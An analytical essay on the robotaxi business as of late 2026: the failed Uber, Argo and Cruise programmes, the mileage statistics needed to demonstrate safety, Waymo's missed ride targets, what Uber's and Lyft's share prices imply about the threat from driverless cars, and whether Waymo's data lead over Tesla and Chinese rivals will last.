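Uber started its self-driving unit in 2015, largely by hiring researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, feared that a rival with driverless cars could undercut Uber's fares and destroy the company. In March 2018 one of the unit's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

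Investors still valued Uber's self-driving unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019, when Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put in $1 billion. But the unit was losing about half a billion dollars a year. When the pandemic cut demand for rides, Dara Khosrowshahi, Kalanick's successor, had already promised shareholders a profit on Uber's own adjusted measure by the end of 2021. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another developer, in return for shares. The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion and included a $400 million investment by Uber in Aurora. Afterward Uber owned 26% of Aurora and no longer had to pay for the unit's engineering. The news site The Information had put the unit's total spending at about $2.5 billion.

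Ford relied on Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company, for its planned 2021 self-driving car. Ford promised Argo $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen later committed $2.6 billion in cash and assets at a valuation of about $7 billion. A 2021 deal with Lyft implied a peak valuation of $12.4 billion, but Lyft got its 2.5% stake in exchange for data and access to its app, so that figure is weaker evidence of Argo's value than a price paid in cash.

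Argo's cars were improving when the company closed. In May 2022 it began carrying its own employees in Miami and Austin in cars without safety drivers. It then looked for new investors as interest rates rose but found none. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford moved its money to driver-assistance features it could sell sooner.

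GM spent more than either. It bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. Cruise raised $7.25 billion in the year before it postponed its launch in July 2019, according to Claims Journal's *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019). Dan Ammann, who ran Cruise, wrote in a post carried by The Auto Channel (2019) that the cars needed many more test miles. He told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that he still saw "a clear line of sight" to regulators' approval. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco almost three years after the postponement. By then investors had valued it at more than $30 billion, and GM had told them that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

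On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

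Cruise restarted some testing in 2024 but never resumed carrying passengers without a driver. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding its robotaxis. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had lost its permits and its credibility with regulators because of the crash, but GM chose not to pay for a second attempt, though it could have.

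The three programmes together cost roughly $16 billion, about as much as Waymo raised in February 2026. All three depended on parent companies that had other uses for the money. Alphabet could afford to wait longer, which may explain Waymo's survival just as well as any difference in engineering does.

### Why the forecasts failed

Most driving is routine, and a car can learn it fairly quickly. The difficulty is the huge number of rare situations. Waymo met some of these on California's freeways in November 2026, after well over 200 million driverless miles. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. The state had recorded similar incidents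 in May, and it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. A forecaster in 2016 could not have listed every such case, let alone estimated how long each would take to fix.

A developer also has to show that its cars are safe, which takes many miles because serious crashes are rare. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is 3. So if the fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

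*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. GM expected Cruise to reach a million test miles a month by early 2018. Waymo's fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week by late November 2026, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch.

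| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time at Cruise's 2018 pace | Time at Waymo's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 23 years | 46 weeks |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 4 months | 5 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 7 weeks | 2 days |

GM promised a launch within about two years, which was too little time to show by test miles alone that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did. It had to rely on simulation, data on less serious crashes, and engineering judgment.

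A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test, because it would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. When the software changes, the developer also has to argue that miles driven on the old version still count.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026 and, by the company's analysis, had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are common enough for that many miles to give a fairly firm answer, but deaths are too rare. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes where other vehicles ran into stopped Waymo cars. Waymo's cars seem not to have caused either crash, but if those deaths are counted,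 the company is still short of the 580 million miles needed for a similarly firm answer about deaths.

Tesla has far less evidence. Its customers had travelled 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car by July 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Even without a single crash, those miles would show only that Tesla's cars crash less than once every 127,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles.

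Demonstrations also misled forecasters. In 2010 Google's cars finished ten difficult 100-mile routes without human help, a challenge set by the company's founders, but the public could not ride without a driver until ten years later. California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 help explain why. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars almost 162,000 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles. At that rate, a ten-mile demonstration has about a 95% chance of needing no help. An audience would probably see what looked like a finished product, even though the California service needed help about 1,800 times a day.

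A service also needs depots, cleaners, permits and enough cars to keep waits short. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reported that Tesla had trouble with this a year after its launch. Before the launch, Musk had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere". Reuters reported that in July 2026 the company's head of vehicle engineering told analysts that rules differ from city to city. Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat car without a steering wheel. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that Tesla's staff still have to move stuck Cybercabs by remote control, and that the software that would let private owners do so is unfinished.

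Public dates might not have been more accurate even with better engineering estimates, because companies gained so much from announcing early ones. An early date helped attract investors and engineers, and a company that gave a later date than its rivals looked behind. GM's self-driving staff had grown from about 90 to 1,200 by the time it announced its plan to launch in 2019, and Cruise raised most of its $7.25 billion while that date still stood. The harm from missing a date came later and was often small.

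Tesla's investors may have become less forgiving. Its shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings in July 2026. They fell almost 10% the day after Musk and his colleagues spoke more cautiously about robotaxis, a loss of more than $140 billion, or about what Waymo is worth. The earnings report contained other news, so that caution may explain only part of the fall. Still, the fall suggests why a chief executive might put off giving a realistic date. But the promises weren't just salesmanship, since GM is unlikely to have spent $10 billion on something it did not believe in.

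### Waymo's million rides a week

The most important date now approaching is the end of 2026. In December 2025, Waymo wrote in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by then. By February, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was saying it would pass a million, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

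Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides in late March and has given no higher number since. FutureSearch noted that Alphabet left the figure out of its July and October earnings calls, and that on 17 November a spokesperson said only that Waymo gave over half a million trips a week. The headline of Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, suggests about 920,000 a week, which is hard to reconcile with any of the other counts.

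Waymo probably provides a little over half a million rides a week. California's regulator counted about 357,000 a week in the state in September, which by Hubbard's calculation was up 50% on a year earlier but only 8% above April's peak of 330,400. California supplied about two-thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring. If that share held, the national total in September was about 540,000 a week. New cities outside California could make it higher, and FutureSearch puts it between 550,000 and 700,000.

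Waymo's fleet is also too small for a million rides a week, which would take 8,000 cars at 125 rides per car. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wanted that many by the end of the year, but its recall filings in November covered 4,488. More cars may not bring proportionally more rides. In California, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides.

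Waymo would therefore have to nearly double its rides in the last weeks of the year without using freeways. An earlier freeway pause, from May to the end of July, coincided with a fall in its Californian rides. Waymo will almost certainly miss the target by a wide margin. Its rides last doubled in about eleven months, and at that pace they would grow from 540,000 in September to a million in the summer of 2027. If the whole company grew only as fast as its Californian service did between April and September, it would reach a million around the start of 2030.

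### How much the old misses count against today's plans

The table is poor evidence that robotaxis will go on disappointing investors, because people remember bold promises that failed. If forty companies each set a date and ten met it, a list of the ten most famous failures would show no successes, although the real rate was one in four. Few people keep a list of Waymo's smaller plans, such as its openings in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026. The table also leaves out start-ups that closed before anyone had heard of them, so a complete list might look better or worse.

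Even a perfect sample would be better evidence about dates than about whether the business will eventually succeed. Companies have reasons to promise early dates whether or not their technology will work, so missed dates are likely in both cases. Suppose a company misses 90% of its dates if robotaxis will eventually be profitable and 95% if they never will. An investor who starts at even odds and sees ten independent misses should lower the chance of success only to about 37%. In practice the reduction should be smaller still, because the actual misses shared causes.

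Waymo's growth is stronger evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The company gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 500,000 in March 2026, a fifty-fold rise. If such growth is five times as likely in a world where robotaxis eventually become profitable as in one where they don't, the investor's probability rises from 37% to about 74%. These probabilities are only illustrative, and the growth shows that the cars work and that people will pay for the rides, but not that the business is profitable. Growth has also slowed sharply since the spring. Still, many of the old doubts were about whether a car could carry the public without a driver at all, and Waymo has shown that it can.

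In 2021 investors valued Cruise and Waymo at about $30 billion each, and almost nobody could have known which company would survive. Someone who put equal sums into the two that year would have had about 1.6 times the money by February 2026, counting Cruise as worthless and allowing for Waymo's new shares. That is a return of between 10% and 11% a year, slightly less than the 12% assumed in the earlier valuation, so buyers in 2021 seem to have paid slightly too much for the pair.

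The record is most useful for correcting dates. Brin's forecast took 1.6 times as long as promised to come true, GM's first city a little over twice as long, and Waymo's driverless service near Phoenix about four times as long. If Waymo has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, that fleet will have taken about twice as long as the Jaguar plan allowed. Doubling a company's stated wait is therefore a reasonable first guess, though perhaps generous to the company, since it leaves out promises that were never met. Doubling Waymo's October 2026 estimate of fourteen months would move the 20,000 cars to early 2029. If its profits also came fourteen months late, Waymo would be worth about 12% less today.

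## What the share prices of Uber and Lyft say about the threat

If Waymo's fleet grows more slowly than planned, Uber keeps its ride profits for longer. Uber's and Waymo's shareholders are therefore making opposite bets on much the same forecast, and Uber's share price gives some evidence of how worried its shareholders are.

### Why a growing company can look cheap

The earlier formula, k = 1 / (r − g), gives a multiple of 20 for a company whose profit grows 3% a year forever, at an 8% discount rate. If there is also a 3% chance each year, h, that a competitor wipes out the profit for good, the multiple becomes roughly 1 / (r + h − g), or about 12. The company would still report growing profits every year until the competitor arrived, so its accounts would not explain the low price.

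A distant threat can do this because much of a company's value comes from profits many years away. In the 8% and 3% example, profits after year ten account for (1.03 / 1.08)^10, or 62%, of the value. If investors became certain that the business would end after ten years, the multiple would drop from 20 to below 8, even if their profit forecasts for those ten years stayed the same.

### What investors pay for a dollar of profit

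Uber's multiple depends heavily on how one measures profit. Its net profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 25 cents a share, or $1 a year at that pace, so at $71.04 the shares cost 71 times profit. But that quarter included the large loss on Uber's stakes in other companies. Adjusted profit, which leaves out that loss and some other items, was 88 cents a share according to secwatch.observer, and the multiple on that basis is 20. On free cash flow it is 14, but this makes the shares look cheaper than they are, because Uber pays its staff partly in shares, which is a cost to its owners but uses no cash. Adjusted profit is probably the most useful measure.

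A year earlier, on 3 November 2025, Uber's shares closed at $99.72 (Reuters, 2025), which made the company worth about $207 billion. The table annualizes each year's third-quarter figures. Lyft's adjusted profit is its net loss with the quarter's legal, tax and regulatory charges added back.

| Price divided by | Uber, November 2025 | Uber, November 2026 | Lyft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted profit | 38 | 20 | 16 |
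| Operating profit | 47 | 26 | – |
| Free cash flow | 23 | 14 | – |
| Gross bookings | 1.04 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Uber's adjusted profit per share rose 35% in that year, but its share price fell 29% while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 12%. In November 2025 Uber traded at 29 times forecast profit, compared with about 23 for the index in late 2025. By early August 2026 Uber's multiple had fallen to about 18, below the S&P 500 average, according to *Uber Robotaxi合作突生变故 Waymo分手拖累股价表现* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. *無人計程車夾擊引發估值重挫 Uber股價較歷史高點折價三成* (吳, 2026) reported that it was 16.4 by 23 November.

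Lyft's shares are only a little cheaper than Uber's relative to adjusted profit, even though Lyft has no large delivery business to fall back on. Investors pay about half as much for each dollar of Lyft's bookings as for each dollar of Uber's, but Lyft also keeps less of that dollar as profit, so the gap is weak evidence that they think Lyft is in more danger.

DoorDash, which delivers meals and groceries, has much less to fear from robotaxis. After its results in November 2025 it was worth about $85 billion, nearly 90 times its annual net profit at that quarter's rate. This multiple was much higher than Uber's, but DoorDash was spending heavily on expansion, which reduced its profit. For each dollar of customers' orders, investors paid about 85 cents for DoorDash and $1.04 for Uber. The comparison therefore doesn't show that robotaxis were already lowering Uber's share price, which had yet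 to take most of its fall.

### How much of Uber's price depends on the years after 2036

Uber's adjusted profit is about $7.2 billion a year. The table shows the present value of that profit under three assumptions, using a discount rate of 10% a year. In the first and third rows, profit grows 3% a year after the first decade.

| Uber's profit | Value of the first ten years | Value of later years | Total |
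|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 12% a year for ten years | $80 billion | $127 billion | $206 billion |
| Grows 12% a year for ten years, then disappears | $80 billion | Nothing | $80 billion |
| Grows 7% a year for ten years | $62 billion | $80 billion | $142 billion |

At 12% growth, 61% of Uber's value comes from profits after year ten. Its actual price of $145 billion would then cover the first decade's profits and leave $65 billion for later profits, about half of what they would be worth if they were safe. An investor could read this as even odds that Uber's business survives past 2036. But growth of just over 7% would give the same price with no robotaxi threat.

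The first reading seems too pessimistic to be the whole explanation. Szumski noted that delivery bookings are now within $1 billion of ride bookings, and robotaxis threaten deliveries much less. If deliveries earned half of Uber's profit and were safe, halving the value of later years would mean that rides were worth almost nothing after 2036. Rides probably earn more than half of the profit, so the implied loss would be slightly less severe. Still, investors are more likely to have combined some fear of robotaxis with an expectation of slower growth.

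Investors had other reasons to expect slower growth. The number of trips on Uber rose 16% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, down from 22% a year earlier. Szumski pointed to driver shortages abroad, caused partly by high fuel prices. Uber's revenue per user fell 3.6%, according to FinancialContent. Interest rates may have mattered too. In September the television host Jim Cramer said the yield on 30-year American government bonds was the highest in 24 years, according to 24/7 Wall St. Higher yields lower the value of distant profits most, but they would have hurt other companies too, so they cannot easily explain why Uber fell while the index rose.

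吳 attributed the low multiple mainly to investors' fear that cheap, safe robotaxis would destroy Uber's business of matching riders with human drivers. Analysts seem less alarmed. In August, 86% of the 58 who cover Uber rated it a buy, 中财网 reported, though analysts rate most shares favourably. After reports that Waymo might end its exclusive arrangement with Uber, Morningstar cut its estimate of Uber's value by 11%, from $85 a share to $76, or about $18 billion in total. This is the clearest available figure for how much one analyst thought the news reduced Uber's value. Szumski kept the $76 estimate in November but rated its uncertainty "Very High", partly because Uber may have to buy robotaxis itself if Waymo keeps entering cities alone.

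### From a matter of survival to a larger market

Uber's managers first presented self-driving cars as an opportunity. At a technology conference in 2014, Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, said rides were expensive because passengers also paid for "the other dude in the car". He argued that without a driver, using Uber would cost less than owning a car. By August 2016 he was describing self-driving cars as a threat, telling Business Insider that if another company had them first and offered a much cheaper or better service, "Uber is no longer a thing".

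In the document it published in April 2019, before listing its shares, Uber warned investors that competitors might introduce self-driving cars first and use them to undercut its fares. It noted that Waymo had already opened a commercial service, and that Uber's own work on self-driving cars might anger its drivers because the cars could eventually reduce the need for them. But it also predicted a long period in which self-driving cars would handle some trips while people drove most of the others. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how worried managers were. Uber's annual report for 2024 still included a similar warning.

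Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, now argues that robotaxis will enlarge the market by making rides cheaper, and that their owners will want Uber's customers to keep the cars busy. According to 中财网, he said in 2026 that Uber's business remained very healthy in San Francisco and other places where Waymo had operated for some time. That is consistent with a growing market, but Uber could grow in a city while losing share there.

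Each chief executive's account suited his plans. Kalanick was asking investors to pay for a costly self-driving unit, and a threat to Uber's survival justified the spending. Khosrowshahi disposed of that unit and needs robotaxi partners and patient shareholders. The facts also changed. When Kalanick spoke, no robotaxi company had shown that it would put cars on another company's app, but several have since put them on Uber's.

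### Share prices on days of robotaxi news

On the evening of 10 October 2024, Tesla showed its Cybercab but gave few details about how or when a service would begin. Tesla's shares fell about 9% the next day. Uber's rose 10.8%, adding almost $18 billion to its value, apparently because investors had feared a more convincing plan from Tesla.

Eight weeks later, on 5 December, Waymo announced that it would open in Miami through its own app, with the fleet company Moove looking after the cars. Uber's shares fell 9.6%, which cut its market value by roughly $15 billion. Rides in one city are hardly worth that much to Uber, so investors must have changed their minds about something larger, such as how fast Waymo would spread or whether it needed Uber. Lyft fell about 10% that day although it had no deal with Waymo to lose, so worry about one contract cannot explain both falls.

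| Day | News | Uber | S&P 500 | Uber net of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | Tesla's Cybercab event the evening before | +10.8% | +0.6% | +10.2 points |
| 18 November 2024 | Report that Donald Trump's advisers wanted federal rules to help self-driving cars | −5.4% | +0.4% | −5.8 points |
| 5 December 2024 | Waymo's plan for Miami | −9.6% | −0.2% | −9.4 points |
| 4 November 2025 | Uber's results, with profit below forecasts | About −7% in the morning | −1.2% at the close | About −6 points |
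| Late July 2026 | Report that Waymo might end its exclusive arrangement with Uber | −4% | Not reported | Unknown |
| 4 November 2026 | Uber's results; Waymo's plan to end the arrangement in 2028 | About +6% | +1.6% | About +5 points |

Smith (2025), in *Uber says ‘unpredictable’ issues involving ‘legal proceedings or governmental investigations’*, attributed the 2025 fall to disappointing profit, which included a $479 million legal charge, and to a cautious forecast. Uber's shares can therefore move by 6 or 7% without any robotaxi news. The November 2024 fall is hard to interpret for a different reason, because a change in federal rules would help Tesla, Waymo and Uber's own partners at once. Investors evidently expected Uber to lose on balance, but the fall does not show which rival they feared.

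On 4 November 2026, Uber reported its third-quarter earnings, and news came out that Waymo planned to end Uber's exclusive arrangement in Austin and Atlanta. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) reported that the arrangement would end in January 2028 and that riders would be able to book Waymo's cars directly. Waymo's co-chief executive called getting one of its cars through Uber a "crapshoot". Uber's shares still rose 4.4% from that morning's opening price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026). The gain was roughly 6% from the previous day's level of about $67.

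Waymo's plan may have reduced Uber's gain that day, but nobody can tell by how much from the closing price, because other events could also have moved the shares. Uber had published its results that morning. FinancialContent counted the adjusted profit as slightly above analysts' forecasts, while 24/7 Wall St. counted it as slightly below. DoorDash had also agreed to buy the grocery-delivery company Instacart, which had held talks with Uber. The whole market was rising that day, the day after the American midterm elections.

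A share price also reacts only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. Suppose Waymo's departure would cost Uber $14 billion, and the July report raised investors' estimate of its probability from 30% to 70%. Uber's value should then have fallen by 40% of $14 billion, or $5.6 billion, which is about the 4% it actually fell. When Waymo confirmed the plan in November, Uber's value would have fallen by only the remaining 30%, or $4.2 billion, and good results could easily hide a loss of that size. With different probabilities, the same July fall would imply a much larger or smaller total cost.

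Economists use event studies to deal with some of these problems. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market, then subtract that expected move from its actual return on the day of the news:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × R_m)

R is the share's return, R_m is the market's return, β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's average drift. The last column of the table uses a cruder version, with β set to 1 and α to 0. If Uber's β is 1.3 rather than 1, its abnormal return on 4 November 2026 falls by about half a percentage point, so the simplification matters little on most of these days.

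No one seems to have published a formal event study of how robotaxi news affects Uber's shares. A researcher doing one would have to choose the events before looking at the prices, because journalists mostly write about days when the shares moved a lot. A list built from dramatic headlines would probably omit the day in June 2026 when Waymo's cars left Uber's app in Phoenix, ending a three-year pilot (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*).

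If Uber's shares typically move 2% a day for reasons unrelated to self-driving announcements, a fall of 4% or more, like July's, would happen by chance on about one trading day in 44. A 9.4-point fall like the one after the Miami announcement would almost never happen by chance, so investors very probably reacted to that news. Averaging over five well-chosen days would cut the random error to about 0.9 points, enough to detect a typical reaction of 2 points or more. But even a precise average would not show how much of each announcement investors had already expected, so it could not show how much profit they think Uber will lose.

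## Whether the first company's technical lead lasts

Fears for Uber's profit and hopes for Waymo's both draw on the argument that the first company with reliable driverless cars will take most of the market. The argument has four premises:

1. The leader's driving system stays clearly better than its rivals' for many years.
2. The company with the most cars in a city can offer shorter waits and keep its cars busier, so its local lead grows.
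3. Driverless rides become much cheaper than rides with a driver, so most passengers switch.
4. The company that runs the cars keeps most of the profit.

If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 24% chance that all four are true. If one of them is false, Waymo could still do well in a large market, but it would probably have to share that market.

In Waymo's announcement of its February 2026 funding round, two of its investors endorsed the first premise. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia credited the company with a "compounding data advantage". Jared Middleman of Dragoneer said that its cars drove better than any human or competing system and that "that lead will endure". Both have an interest in promoting Waymo because their firms had just bought shares, though the investment also suggests that they believe what they said. The data advantage Buhler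 described might sustain the lead because more cars collect more data, engineers use the data to improve the driving, and better driving attracts riders whose fares pay for more cars.

### Where a bigger fleet improves the product

In *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars* (2017), the technology analyst Benedict Evans looked for this mechanism in each layer of the business. He expected sensors and batteries to become commodities. Making more lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, lowers the cost of each one, but a car's lidar doesn't work better when other cars use the same model. On Windows and the iPhone, users attracted app developers, and the apps attracted more users. Evans didn't expect this to happen with cars because he thought nobody would choose a car by the apps it runs.

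Evans thought that booking apps had their own network effects, largely separate from the driving, so success in self-driving software would not automatically bring success in bookings, or vice versa. In his example, a GM car could drive itself with Waymo's software and take bookings through Lyft.

The driving software was different because it depends on maps and driving data. Most self-driving cars carry a detailed three-dimensional model of each street and compare it with what their sensors detect. A car that uses the map can also update it, so a company with 500,000 cars would have more current maps than one with 10,000, and its cars would meet fewer surprises. Recordings of other road users help the software predict what a cyclist or driver will do next, and they make simulations more realistic. Waymo drove a billion simulated miles in 2016, about 19 million a week, compared with 25,000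 a week on real roads.

Evans then asked how much data a company needs. A search engine can almost always give more relevant results, but driving skill seems to have a limit, because a car that spends a year in Naples without getting confused has little room to improve. If five or ten companies can get near that limit, carmakers will buy self-driving systems much as they buy airbags, but if only Waymo can, it will be able to set its own terms. Evans left the question open, and added that progress in machine learning might sharply reduce the data needed.

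### How soon extra miles stop helping

A rough calculation shows how the benefit levels off for maps. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, covering over 860 square kilometres. Those cars are about three-tenths of its fleet. Waymo's whole fleet averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), so the San Francisco cars probably drove about 1.2 million miles a week.

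If the area has 5,000 miles of road, a Waymo car passes each stretch about every 45 minutes on average. A rival with a tenth as many cars would pass about every seven hours. Both fleets would pass often enough to record a new traffic light, but only Waymo's would be likely to have spotted a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

The formula used earlier for fatal crashes also gives the chance that a fleet's driving data includes at least one example of a rare situation. If the situation arises once every N miles on average, the chance after n miles is 1 − e^(−n/N). The table compares a newcomer's 10 million miles, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and the 2.9 billion miles that Tesla's 3.2 million American cars would drive in a month at 30 miles a day each.

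| How often the situation arises | Newcomer, 10 million miles | Waymo, 271 million miles | Tesla owners' cars, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Once in 10 million miles | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Once in 100 million miles | 10% | 93% | Over 99% |
| Once in 1 billion miles | 1% | 24% | 94% |

Waymo's advantage over the newcomer is greatest for situations that arise about once in 100 million miles. Each kind is too rare to matter much alone, but there may be a great many kinds, though nobody knows how many. If there are 1,000, Waymo's fleet meets one of them every 100,000 miles, or about 39 times a week, and the newcomer has never seen nine-tenths of the kinds. The table overstates Waymo's advantage if good software can handle a strange situation because it resembles familiar ones.

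Recording a problem doesn't fix it, either. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Waymo's cars were still driving into these zones "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo had the largest stock of driverless data in America and six months to work on a known fault, so the data advantage seems to compound more slowly than Buhler's phrase suggests.

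Evans's point about machine learning may also be coming true. Baidu, the Chinese search company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, is training its cars in an AI model of the road environment, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Pony.ai uses reinforcement learning, in which software practises in simulation and adjusts its decisions according to the results. In its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the company credits this method with taking its software beyond the limits of human driving data. It also says rivals would struggle to copy the result, though Baidu announced its own simulator in the same month.

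If engineers can simulate situations that occur once in 100 million miles, a newcomer needs far fewer miles of real driving. But a simulator can be wrong about how a road crew waves traffic through, and engineers need real recordings to detect the error. Waymo has simulators too, so simulation narrows its lead only if it helps companies with little data more than it helps Waymo.

### Tesla's supervised miles and Waymo's driverless ones

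If Tesla's customers each drive 30 miles a day, together they drive more miles in three days than Waymo's cars have driven without a driver since 2020. Axios reported in April 2026 that about 1.1 million of those customers subscribe to Tesla's supervised driving system, which steers and brakes while they watch the road.

Tesla's engineers can use this fleet to find rare situations and study how people handle them. A driver taking over also points to a possible mistake by the software. But some drivers take over only because they are impatient, and after a takeover the engineers can't see whether the car would have stopped in time. A driverless car has to handle the situation itself or ask for remote help, so Waymo's engineers can see the outcome.

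Supervised miles are also poor evidence of how safe the cars would be without a driver. Suppose that once every 50,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and attentive drivers catch 99% of these mistakes. The supervised cars will crash about once every 5 million miles, far less often than human drivers do. Without a driver, they would crash about once every 50,000 miles, more than ten times as often as people do.

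Tesla's robotaxis use eight cameras, while Waymo's latest cars have 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, according to The Economist. In 2017 Evans said nobody could yet interpret the data Tesla was collecting well enough to drive a car with it, because computers could not build an accurate enough model of the street from camera images alone.

Tesla's software has since improved enough for the company to remove its monitors from many cars. Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them in August 2026. Tesla's total driverless mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). By mid-October, its highest weekly mileage was 558,000.

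Elon Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest" after comparing Tesla's best week in Austin, 438,000 driverless miles, with Waymo's weekly average there for the spring, 406,000. Lambert pointed out this mismatch and added that Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

Tesla's lag behind Waymo depends on the measure. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla did. It passed a million driverless miles in January 2023, a little over three and a half years before Tesla. It first drove about 558,000 miles a week in the spring of 2024, two and a half years before Tesla. The gap has therefore halved in less than a year of Tesla's driverless service. Some of that change reflects how quickly Tesla was willing and allowed to add cars, and mileage is a poor measure of how safely they drive.

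On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether the total includes supervised rides or testing. If it counts only driverless miles, Tesla must have averaged at least 840,000 a week since mid-October, about one and a half times its best week before that. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the total includes supervised miles.

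Total recorded miles and driverless miles probably both help a company without giving it a decisive lead. Tesla has long led in recorded miles without winning the race, and it gained a lot of ground in 2026 despite trailing in driverless miles. Tesla could even win a winner-take-most market. Axios wrote in April that if Tesla solved its remaining problems with unsupervised driving, "it could be game over".

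### Who gives driverless rides in late 2026

Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel. By November it had driven more than 3 million miles and carried nearly a million passengers (The Las Vegas Focal, *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District*, 2026). Its cars joined Uber's app in Las Vegas that month, and paid service in Los Angeles is due in 2027 (Technopolis News, *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas*, 2026). Its San Francisco rides were still free in September (TechSpot, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*, 2026), so its passenger count is better evidence about the cars than about what people will pay.

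The Chinese companies are closer to Waymo in size. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). That is about 1.6 million miles a week, roughly 40% of Waymo's pace in the spring, though some of those miles may have had a safety driver. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). Together, the two have more vehicles than Waymo.

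| Company | Driverless rides for the public since | Behind Waymo | Size in 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2020, near Phoenix | – | About 4,000 cars in October | DiMauro |
| Baidu | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | Just under two years | 30 cities, some only for tests | 杨 |
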